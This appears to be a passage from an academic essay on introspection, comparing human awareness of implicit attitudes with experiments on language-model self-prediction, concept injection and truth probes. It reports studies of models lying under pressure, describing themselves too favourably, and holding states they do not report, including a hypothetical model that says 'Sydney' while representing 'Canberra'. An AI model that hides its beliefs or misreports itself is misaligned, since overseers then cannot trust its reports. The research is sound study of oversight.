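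In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues explained the test to people, showed them the groups it would compare, and asked them to predict their own results before taking it. Three comparisons paired Black, Asian or Latino people with white people, one paired celebrities with ordinary people, and one paired children with adults. For each participant, Hahn and colleagues correlated the five predictions with the five scores. The median correlation was about 0.65, which is high for attitudes that people supposedly can't detect in themselves.

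Later replications support the finding. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 of them and found an average correlation of 0.56, after correcting for the skewed distribution of individual results. The correlation was stronger in the laboratory (0.61) than online (0.37).

These correlations are calculated within each person, so someone who predicts a stronger bias on the tests where she shows a stronger bias does well, even if she underestimates every bias. A correlation between people measures whether those who predict the most bias also show the most. In a German sample of 359 people, Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, found a median within-person correlation of 0.65, but an average between-person correlation of only 0.21.

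Embarrassment seems to be part of the reason. Participants mostly avoided predicting that they would be more than "slightly more positive" towards one social group than another. When Goedderz and Hahn asked 105 people at the University of Cologne to predict their reactions to baked goods such as croissants and cake, compared with plain bread, the participants used the whole scale. The correlation between people rose to 0.39, even though the reactions were about as strong on average as those to social groups. So people can know the pattern of their attitudes and still describe each one too mildly, which may explain why so many are surprised by their results. A model that has learned to hedge might do something similar, and an experimenter who looked only at its choice of words would underestimate what it could report.

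### Do people know their attitudes, or work them out?

A person could accurately predict her own prejudices without looking inward, by guessing that she shares those of her society. An observer could make the same inference, and researchers have tried several ways to distinguish it from privileged access.

Goedderz and Hahn compared each person's predictions with those of another participant chosen at random, and repeated the pairing 1,000 times. For social groups, the other participant's predictions alone were quite good, with an average coefficient of 0.42. When both sets went into the same statistical model, the coefficient was 0.43 for the person's own predictions and 0.22 for the other participant's. For baked goods, the figures were 0.39 and 0.06. People could still predict their own reactions to baked goods, but another participant's predictions were nearly useless because tastes in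 baked goods vary more than prejudices do.

A study of gender stereotypes found a similar result. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) asked 86 people to predict how strongly they would associate men and women with things like mathematics and language. Participants' predictions had a coefficient of 0.63 and were more accurate than those of random others. A gut feeling of liking or disliking wouldn't help much with this task, so people may have noticed instead how easily each association came to mind.

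But comparing a person with a random stranger is a weak test, because only the person can draw on what they have said, done and read. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar point in 1977 about the reasons people give for their choices. Shoppers tended to pick the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, but said they chose it for its quality. Nisbett and Wilson argued that such explanations often come from general theories about why people do things, which an observer could apply just as well. That view is disputed, and the psychologist Adam Morris and colleagues have more recently presented evidence that people can introspect on the processes behind their choices.

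Experimenters can remove the influence of a person's background knowledge by creating a new attitude in the laboratory. Morris and Benedek Kurdi studied awareness of implicit attitudes on a large scale in 2023. In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024) then tested 4,448 people on attitudes induced by the experimenters, and concluded that people who successfully predict their implicit attitudes do so by inference.

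*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, a preprint, reports a particularly demanding version of the test, run in eight experiments with 6,794 people. The experimenters pushed people's implicit and explicit evaluations of something new in opposite directions, so that someone who consciously came to like it would tend to show a negative reaction on the implicit measure. If people could sense the implicit reaction, their predictions of it should have followed it. On average, they followed the explicit evaluation instead. Individual predictions were related to implicit scores (0.35) among people whose two evaluations agreed, but hardly at all (0.06) among those whose evaluations conflicted.

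This is the best evidence that people infer their implicit attitudes instead of detecting them, because inference and detection should give different answers when implicit and stated attitudes conflict. Such a conflict is also the case that most resembles a model whose answer disagrees with a probe. A report that is accurate only when the hidden state agrees with the stated one could not reveal a conflict between them.

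It is less clear how far the result extends. An earlier version of the preprint concluded that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious, but the revised version says only that the findings are hard to reconcile with privileged access to *experimentally induced* ones. The narrower conclusion seems right, since an attitude formed minutes ago may be too faint to notice even if a lifelong one is not. Some evidence suggests that people have access even to new attitudes. In *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik and Bayha (2025) showed some people a new stimulus 30 times, too briefly for them to see it consciously, and didn't show it to others. Only those who had been exposed to it predicted their implicit evaluations accurately, and they couldn't have inferred those evaluations from exposures they hadn't noticed. But the study had only 204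 participants, and it didn't test implicit reactions that conflicted with explicit ones.

### From predicting an attitude to avowing it

Even if people had privileged access to their implicit attitudes, they might not be able to avow them. Someone who predicts she will react more warmly to white faces is describing herself, as Moran's patient does when she says she believes she was betrayed. She needn't endorse the reaction and may be ashamed of it.

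The philosopher Jules Holroyd has argued that people know their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behaviour and inferring the attitudes from it. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that Hahn's participants predicted their results before taking the test, and nobody can observe behaviour that hasn't happened yet. But the participants could have drawn on earlier behaviour. A man who has often noticed himself crossing the street to avoid certain strangers can predict his score from that, without introspection.

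But making a prediction sometimes changes what people say about themselves. In *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski had people predict their scores in six studies. In the first three, participants' stated preferences moved closer to their implicit ones and showed more bias. In the last three, making predictions made people more willing to acknowledge that they were racially biased. If nobody had asked them to attend to their reactions, they might have kept denying any bias, and a psychologist might have concluded that they couldn't acknowledge it. The change in stated preferences is closer to an avowal than a predicted score is, though attending to their reactions may have created the preference instead of uncovering it.

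## Self-prediction and the test of privileged access

Goedderz and Hahn compared people's predictions of their own implicit attitudes with predictions made by a stranger who knew nothing about them. Researchers who study language models can run a stricter test by training a second model on thousands of examples of the first model's behavior. If the first model still predicts its own behavior more accurately than the second does, that is some evidence of privileged access.

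### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, turned this comparison into a method that many later studies use or criticise. It has five steps:

1. Researchers give a model a short prompt, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and record how it continues. Say it writes "Fuji".
2. In a separate conversation, they ask what the second letter of its response to that prompt would be. The correct answer is "u". They don't ask for the whole response, because the model could then get the answer right by ignoring the question and continuing the prompt.
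3. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on about 30,000 questions like this with the correct answers. Call the result M1.
4. They train a different model, M2, on the same number of questions about M1's behaviour.
5. They ask both models about M1's responses to kinds of prompt that neither met in this training, and compare their accuracy.

Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

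Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always giving the most common answer would. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.5% on its own behaviour, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, reached only 31.8% on Llama's. Llama reached 36.6% on GPT-4o's behaviour, compared with GPT-4o's own 49.4%, so neither model was simply better at the task. Extra data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

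A model might predict its own behaviour by memorising a description of itself during training. That description would go out of date if the behaviour changed, so Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour and checked whether the predictions kept up. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training also changed how the model responded to other prompts, but included no questions about what it *would* say. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

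The method failed when the answer depended on a long output. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. They did learn to predict whether they would switch answers when a user asked "Are you sure?", but they had no advantage over other models on this task. Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama. The training also brought no consistent improvement on other tests of self-knowledge, except for one that closely resembled the training task.

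Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 may simulate itself, producing "Fuji" somewhere in its middle layers and picking out the "u" in later ones. This would explain the failures with long responses as well as the successes, since the process has room for one word but probably not for a film review.

### Fevers and thermometers

Binder and colleagues count a model as introspecting on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model trained on the same data and asked the same question does not. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a less demanding "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report.

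Comșa and Shanahan's main example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token from the probabilities it has computed. They asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. With a low setting, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "low". With a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". They count this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They don't count Gemini's account of how it composed a poem, which included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini couldn't have done that, and most likely imitated what human writers say.

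Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. Someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He correctly reports that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge.

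Ann's case suggests they are right to want more than a causal link. After therapy she says, "I must believe that I'm dying". Her statement is accurate, and her belief helped cause it through the behaviour her therapist noticed. So it arguably passes the lightweight test, although it is only a self-attribution.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the temperature reports were accurate. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature behind sentences they and other models had written. They did no better than chance, and were no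 more accurate on their own sentences than on those of other models.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes the elephant case for a different reason. It requires that the state influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. This requirement is close to the question that matters for hidden belief, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes as whether a report depends on internal states that outsiders can't reach or on inference from public evidence.

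The clause about the amount of computing fits hidden belief less well. Song and colleagues cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged access, but on a strict reading it fails their test. Anyone with access to M1 could type in "Near the summits of Mount" and look at the second letter of the reply, which takes less computing than asking M1 the longer hypothetical question. Binder and colleagues admit that one could simply run the model. And if somebody invented a brain scan that revealed Ann's belief with little computing, the belief would not become any more or less conscious, because that depends on where her own report comes from.

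### Knowing oneself or knowing one's relatives

An outsider can predict a model poorly because the two are very different, even if the model has no privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, was designed to address this problem.

It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that only one is grammatical: for instance, "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". There are two ways to find out which one a model prefers. The direct way is to compute the probability that the model gives to each sentence and take the difference of the logarithms:

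Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other way is to ask the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compute the same kind of difference, Δasked, from the probabilities of the two possible answers. If model A can introspect on its own probabilities, its Δasked should correlate more strongly with its Δdirect than with the Δdirect of another model B, even when B is almost identical to A. Some of the 21 models in the study differed only in the random seed used to start training.

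Models chose the grammatical sentence well above chance, both in their answers and in the probabilities they assigned, so they understood the question. But the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. After the researchers controlled for similarity, however, its answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. A second experiment, in which models chose the next word in a text, gave the same result. Some of those texts were nonsense or random strings of words, where no next word was correct, which should have made any self-knowledge easier to detect.

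This doesn't refute *Looking Inward*, whose models also did poorly before they were trained in self-prediction, but it weakens the inference from M1's advantage to privileged access. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and were trained on different data, so those differences may explain some of the gap between 48.5% and 31.8%. A fairer comparison would use an M2 that is nearly identical to M1.

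A similar result appears in a study that tested models on their activations instead of their outputs. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took patterns from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and inserted each into an "explainer" model as if it were a word in the input. They trained the explainer to describe what kind of text produces the pattern, such as "city names", using descriptions from existing interpretability tools as the correct answers. The first column below shows how closely the explainer's descriptions of new patterns matched the reference descriptions. The second shows how well its descriptions predicted complete activations, which it had not seen in training. Both scores are out of 100.

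| Explainer | New patterns | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (an earlier relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (a larger relative) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B (an unrelated model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models explain themselves better than other models do. They also report that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's, and that the earlier Llama did about as well as the model itself. If a related model can read the activations equally well, the advantage looks more like a result of having similar activations than of privileged access. The explainer was also a retrained copy that described patterns from the original, so strictly speaking no model in the experiment explained itself.

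Li and colleagues found a larger advantage when they added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how the answer would change without it. Qwen3 8B was completely right about itself 83.4% of the time, against 58.1% for a Llama with the same training. Before training, Qwen's figure was 8.9%, mostly because it rarely predicted that removing the hint would change anything. The comparison included no close relative of Qwen, so we can't tell whether Qwen would have kept this larger advantage over one.

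The same goes for *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studied the explanations that models give for their answers. It tested whether a model's explanation helped other models predict how that model would behave. In every model family, a model's own explanations helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer. But the substitute explanations all came from models outside the family.

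Other recent results are mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that models estimate the probabilities of their own outputs better than other models do, without fine-tuning. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports no consistent advantage, and a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. At most, these studies show that models sometimes predict their own behaviour better than unrelated models can predict it, usually after training and on short tasks.

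### What models say they would do

Most of the questions people want to ask a model concern its tendencies, such as how often it gives in to pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models on nine sets of such behaviours, including lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often each model did these things in different situations, asked it to predict the rates, and correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

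The average correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when they saw the same questions but predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do. It was higher still, at 0.35, for other models' predictions about themselves. The three most advanced systems in the study, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, had no detectable advantage in self-knowledge over the smaller ones.

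The one difference the word "you" made was that models described themselves too favourably. On harmful behaviours, their predictions for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Ann might similarly give herself better prospects than another patient with the same symptoms. But a model can give a flattering answer without a hidden belief in the truth. It may have learned from its training text that assistants describe themselves as well behaved.

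Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation for why Binder's models succeeded and theirs failed. When a model answers a single prompt, the activations from that run represent the answer, so training can connect a report to that representation. But no single run represents a tendency to give in 30% of the time. If this is right, a truth representation is a better candidate for self-report than a character trait, because researchers find the representation by probing the activations for one piece of text.

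### Why foreseeing "Sydney" discloses nothing

Suppose the Sydney model goes through Binder's training, and someone asks for the second letter of the answer it would give about the capital of Australia. The model replies "y", which correctly predicts its answer but reveals nothing about Canberra. If it had replied "a", the second letter of "Canberra", the researchers would have marked it wrong, because they compare each prediction with what the model actually goes on to say. So a model could predict all its answers perfectly without revealing any belief that contradicts them. Similarly, Ann could predict with complete confidence that she will tell her sister she's going to recover, without revealing any belief that she won't.

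Simulation makes this worse. If the model predicts its answer by running through the computation that leads to "Sydney", then whatever keeps Canberra out of the answer will probably keep it out of the prediction too. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection in the strong sense, but not sufficient. The report must also come from a representation *about* another internal state. A model uses its activations when it classifies a review as positive, but this doesn't show that it is introspecting on them. By this standard, Binder's result may establish privileged access, but it doesn't establish introspection, because simulation would be enough to produce the result.

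The problem remains even if a model can predict how often it would give each answer. Binder's models learned to do this roughly, including for the second and third most likely answers, although their training had covered only the most likely. With the same ability, the Sydney model might report a 30% chance of saying "Canberra", but a model that says "Canberra" in three samples out of ten can already say it. The avowal-gap account requires a model that keeps saying "Sydney", and an accurate forecast for that model would give "Canberra" a probability near zero.

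If the model failed to predict "Sydney", that would be no more informative about the hidden state. People are often surprised by what they say, and they may still believe it.

### Predicting the hotel booking instead

Hahn's participants had a more useful task, because the reactions they predicted could differ from what they said about their attitudes. The equivalent task for a model is to predict behaviour that the contrary representation drives, such as the Sydney model's hotel bookings for visitors to the Australian parliament. In a separate conversation, researchers could ask the model whether the city on the booking would begin with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. The answer would be yes for Canberra and no for Sydney.

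The example is flawed because any outsider who knows where the Australian parliament is would also say "yes". The researchers would need to teach the model a randomly chosen fact that nobody could guess, such as the capital of an invented country. Plunkett and colleagues used randomly generated preferences for the same reason, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* extends their experiment.

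A model could also infer the answer from the wording of the question. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. The original labels tracked whether a short text described something unethical, which a model could judge by reading the text. When they scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched the text's meaning, accuracy fell to nearly the level expected from always choosing the more common label.

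The comparison model should be nearly identical to the original, ideally a copy that lacks the contrary representation but has had the same training in prediction. If researchers alter the representation in the original model, its predictions should change along with its bookings.

If the model passes all of this, information from the contrary representation is reaching its answers about its own behaviour, so the representation is not wholly cut off from self-report. But a correct self-prediction is not yet an avowal. Ann might correctly predict that she'll cancel her next appointment without knowing why. Similarly, the model might simulate the booking and read off the first letter without representing itself as believing anything about the capital. The researchers could then ask for the capital again. If the model now answered "Canberra", the belief would be open to avowal with the right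 prompt, unless the model had only just inferred the answer from its own prediction. If it still answered "Sydney", it would resemble Moran's patient, who can describe herself correctly but can't avow what she believes.

Now suppose the model fails, so that it predicts it will book a Sydney hotel and then books one in Canberra. That would resemble the experiments in which people's predictions of their implicit reactions followed their explicit evaluations whenever the two conflicted. This is the most promising result self-prediction could give for the avowal-gap account, because it would show that the model's predictions of its behaviour match what it avows even where its behaviour doesn't.

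But a model might fail to predict its own booking because a booking takes many steps, and Binder's models could not even predict the length of a response. To rule this out, the same model would have to predict equally long bookings correctly when its statements and activations agree. It should also predict a booking that departs from its usual choice for an ordinary reason, such as a client who can only afford the next town. If it failed only when the contrary representation was responsible, that would be evidence that the representation was unavailable to self-report, though a follower of Stich could still call it subdoxastic.

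Models also mostly need training before they can predict themselves at all, and the training may change them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour and found that the behaviour shifted, so each model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training. If researchers trained the Sydney model on its own bookings, it might start saying that the capital is Canberra. The researchers would not know whether they had given it access to a belief it already had or taught it a new answer. It would be safer to train it on bookings unrelated to Australia and test it on the Australian ones, where its bookings conflict with what it says. Binder's models could also predict themselves on new kinds of prompt, but only for the properties they had been trained to predict.

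## Concept injection: planting a known state and asking about it

A researcher who asks a model about its internal state usually has no independent way to check the answer. With *concept injection*, she puts a pattern for a known concept, such as bread, into the model's activations and then asks the model what it notices. She can then check whether it answers "bread".

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this test in October 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and tried it on nine of the company's Claude models.

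### How to plant a thought

A trial works roughly like this:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at the last token before the reply. She does the same for many other words and subtracts their average. The remainder is the *concept vector* for bread, v.
2. In a new conversation, she tells the model that she can inject thoughts into its activations, and that she will do so on half of the trials.
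3. She asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, she adds the vector to the activations at one layer.
4. On sham trials she asks the same question and adds nothing.

If h stands for the activations that the model would otherwise have had at that layer, and α for the strength of the injection, the altered activations are:

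h′ = h + αv

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it detected a thought, said so before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and was otherwise coherent. The order matters because a model that has already mentioned the concept can identify it by reading its own text. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, began to describe its "typical amphitheaters", then remarked that this was odd and correctly named the injected thought.

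At the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The released models gave no false positives over 100 sham trials. The vectors also didn't increase Opus 4.1's rate of "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so they weren't simply making it agreeable. But when Lindsey didn't tell it about the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

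Models mostly failed to report weak injections, and strong ones dominated the answer, so that a model injected with "vegetables" said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. One response to an injection of the ocean concept was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector may just have made words about the ocean more likely, whatever the model was saying, so this is not necessarily like the case of Ann, whose unhappy manner betrays her when she talks of recovery.

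Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of its own state meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy.* The description is correct.
- *Grounding.* The description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- *Internality.* The influence runs inside the model, unlike in the elephant example, where it ran through the text.
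- *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers that it is in the state, and its description comes from that, instead of putting the state straight into words.

The fourth criterion excludes a case in which someone stimulates a model to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". Nothing in the model represented the fact that it was thinking about love until it had said so. The question of whether there is an injected thought is harder to answer correctly by accident, because the vector for love doesn't encode the word "yes". Lindsey treats correct answers to that question as indirect evidence that a model meets the fourth criterion, but doesn't claim to have shown this directly for any model.

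### Thoughts, text and intentions

A planted concept might make the model misread its input. To check this, Lindsey showed the models a sentence, injected an unrelated concept at the sentence's tokens, and asked them either to name the word they were thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. All the models performed above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

Pictures seem to cause more confusion. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into six models that accept images, and asked each one what it saw and whether it detected an injected thought. Only Google's Gemma 3 27B named the concepts reliably. When the image was blank grey, it detected and named the concept, without claiming to see it, on 34.7% of trials. When the image contained an unrelated object, that fell to 2.7%. Doubling the injection strength raised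 the share of trials on which Gemma said it *saw* the injected object from 22.7% to 51%.

Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 about its intentions. Developers can write part of a model's reply, and the model then continues as if the words were its own. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting a random other concept, or injecting "bread" after the word, didn't have the same effect. So the model's answer depended partly on what its activations had represented before the word appeared.

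Finally, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something else, such as aquariums. The aquarium pattern in their activations was stronger than when he told them not to think about aquariums, but in both cases it was stronger than the patterns for unrelated words. In Opus 4.1 the pattern had faded by the last layer and had no visible effect on the text. A probe for aquariums would therefore have found something the model wasn't saying, although it was there only because Lindsey had asked for it. This meets only the weakest grade of "cannot" report, in which the model does not volunteer the state.

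### Noticing that something is odd

Reporting that a thought is present and identifying it turn out to be quite different abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported a thought on 53.9% of the trials with usable answers, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9% at any layer. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave a false positive on sham trials.

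When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words with no apparent connection to the injected concepts. If the models had partly detected the concept, one would expect related guesses, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect an anomaly without detecting its content, and that when they do name the concept, they do so because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it.

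Three further results support them. When the experimenters made the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, correct naming increased more than detection did. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less. Wrong names came about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer, perhaps because the vector takes time to steer the model away from "apple".

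Even the evidence that the models detect injections is open to some doubt. At many layers, they said "yes" just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Lederman and Mahowald then concentrated on layers where this didn't happen, but at one of those layers, Qwen also said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked about its own injection than to any of these other questions, so it was probably detecting injections to some extent, despite its general suggestibility.

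Gemma is a partial exception to the claim about content. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave it the same injections but asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts, and it gave the exact concept word on only 3.3% of trials. When they asked about injected thoughts, it did so on 31.3%. If the vector merely made Gemma likely to say the word, we would expect Gemma to say it often in answer to the first question too. None of the other models that followed the instructions showed this advantage.

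### Why the default answer is no

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. They broke the model's computation into features, small components that each respond to a particular kind of pattern, and found two groups involved in detection. "Gate" features, in later layers, are active on ordinary trials and push the model towards answering "No". "Evidence carriers", in the layers just after the injection, each respond most strongly to disturbances in a particular direction. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each with a tiny effect, but together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

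To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected a concept but reset the gates to their usual level of activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also tested naming by having the model complete an answer that began "The thought is about". Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separable abilities.

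The habit of saying "No" comes from training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of sham trials, about as often as on real ones. Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo, a model whose developers released copies from each training stage. Training it to imitate good answers did not help. False positives fell to nearly zero, while some true detections remained, only after *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one.

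Other training seems to suppress reports of injected concepts. Assistants learn to refuse certain requests, and many learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, its detection rate at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Many of the denials therefore depended on the refusal training, and the model could detect much more than it reported. Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues likewise found that a Qwen model detected injected concepts in its middle layers but rarely reported them in its answers.

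This is quite close to the active block Stich had in mind, since removing it restored the report. But the state was a disturbance that an experimenter had just caused, and nobody would call that a belief.

### Odd prompts and talkative vectors

In Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by detecting only the second. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they left the activations alone and made the prompt unusual instead. Before the usual instructions, they told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

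Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false positives. But when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they often called a strange prompt an injection too. Singh and colleagues then let them choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and no intervention. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma also failed this three-way test.

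The result weakens the claim that models monitor interventions, which Singh and colleagues were testing, but it is less damaging for the question of hidden belief. Ann can know that she believes she is dying without knowing whether the belief came from her symptoms or from an overheard remark, and Singh and colleagues allow that a genuine monitor could lack information about where its states came from. Their example of a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size is more troubling. Its reports could be accurate and grounded, but no part of the program would represent what the state was about.

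It is hard to establish that a model's report is grounded in the state it describes. The natural test is to change the state and see whether the report changes, but Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the intervention might cause the new state and the new report separately, which they call *causal bypassing*. Injecting "bread" may make the model think about bread, if models think, and may also directly make it say "bread". The report would then be correct without depending on the state.

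Morris and Plunkett thought that naming the injected concept was very vulnerable to this problem but that detecting an injection was safe, because a vector for bread is unrelated to the idea of being injected. In the comments on their post, Derek Shiller replied with a story about a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" into his play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether she feels anything. The playwright has her say yes so that she can then say she sees an aardvark. Similarly, a model that the vector has inclined to talk about bread might answer "yes" only because that answer makes it easier to mention bread next.

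Lindsey tested this by asking the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Answering "no" then gave it just as good a chance to talk about the injected concept, yet Opus 4.1 still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues told models that they would lose credit for mentioning any concept, and the models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives. Shiller's explanation therefore probably doesn't account for most of the detections, though it is still a good explanation of how models come to name the concept.

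### The part of a concept that a model can report

The experiments described so far used each concept vector whole. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic split each vector into two parts, working mainly with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later, on average across a thousand varied prompts. The first part of a concept vector is what a few of these directions could reproduce, and the second is the remainder.

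The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When the researchers injected it alone, Sonnet 4.5 named the concept nearly as often as when they injected the word's own direction. The model rarely named the concept when they injected the remainder, even at several times the strength. The remainder's effect almost disappeared when they also stopped it from re-creating the word directions in later layers.

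This tested naming rather than detection, because the researchers supplied the claim to have detected a thought. The same limitation applies to *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which tested models with a different architecture. After a supplied "Yes", the injected concept was the most likely next word for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93 of 99 in another. Directions chosen for their effect on words predictably affect the model's words, but the rest of the vector does surprisingly little.

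A truth probe can use any pattern in the activations, including the large part of a representation that barely affects what the model reports. A probe that confidently returns "Canberra" might therefore be detecting something the model cannot put into words.

Gurnee and colleagues also produced a split between what a model reported and how it behaved. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the reportable direction for the passage's language with that of another, such as French. When asked what language a Spanish passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when the passage switched to French partway through.

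The differences between the tasks make this a weaker example of the state the avowal-gap account needs. Continuing a text in the same language is routine for a language model. The tasks that required combining the language with other knowledge, such as finding an author, followed the swapped direction, as the stated answer did. In a separate test with 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swapping the reportable part of the intermediate concept redirected the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder redirected it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the swap from affecting the reportable part.

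So access and inferential integration seem to go together in this model, as Stich thought they did in people. The information the model couldn't report was, like a subdoxastic state, useful for little beyond routine processing. Booking a hotel near the Australian parliament takes the kind of reasoning that depended on reportable information, so the experiments give some reason to doubt that a Canberra representation could guide the bookings while remaining unreportable. But the language test used only eight passages, and the method can miss concepts that don't correspond to a single token.

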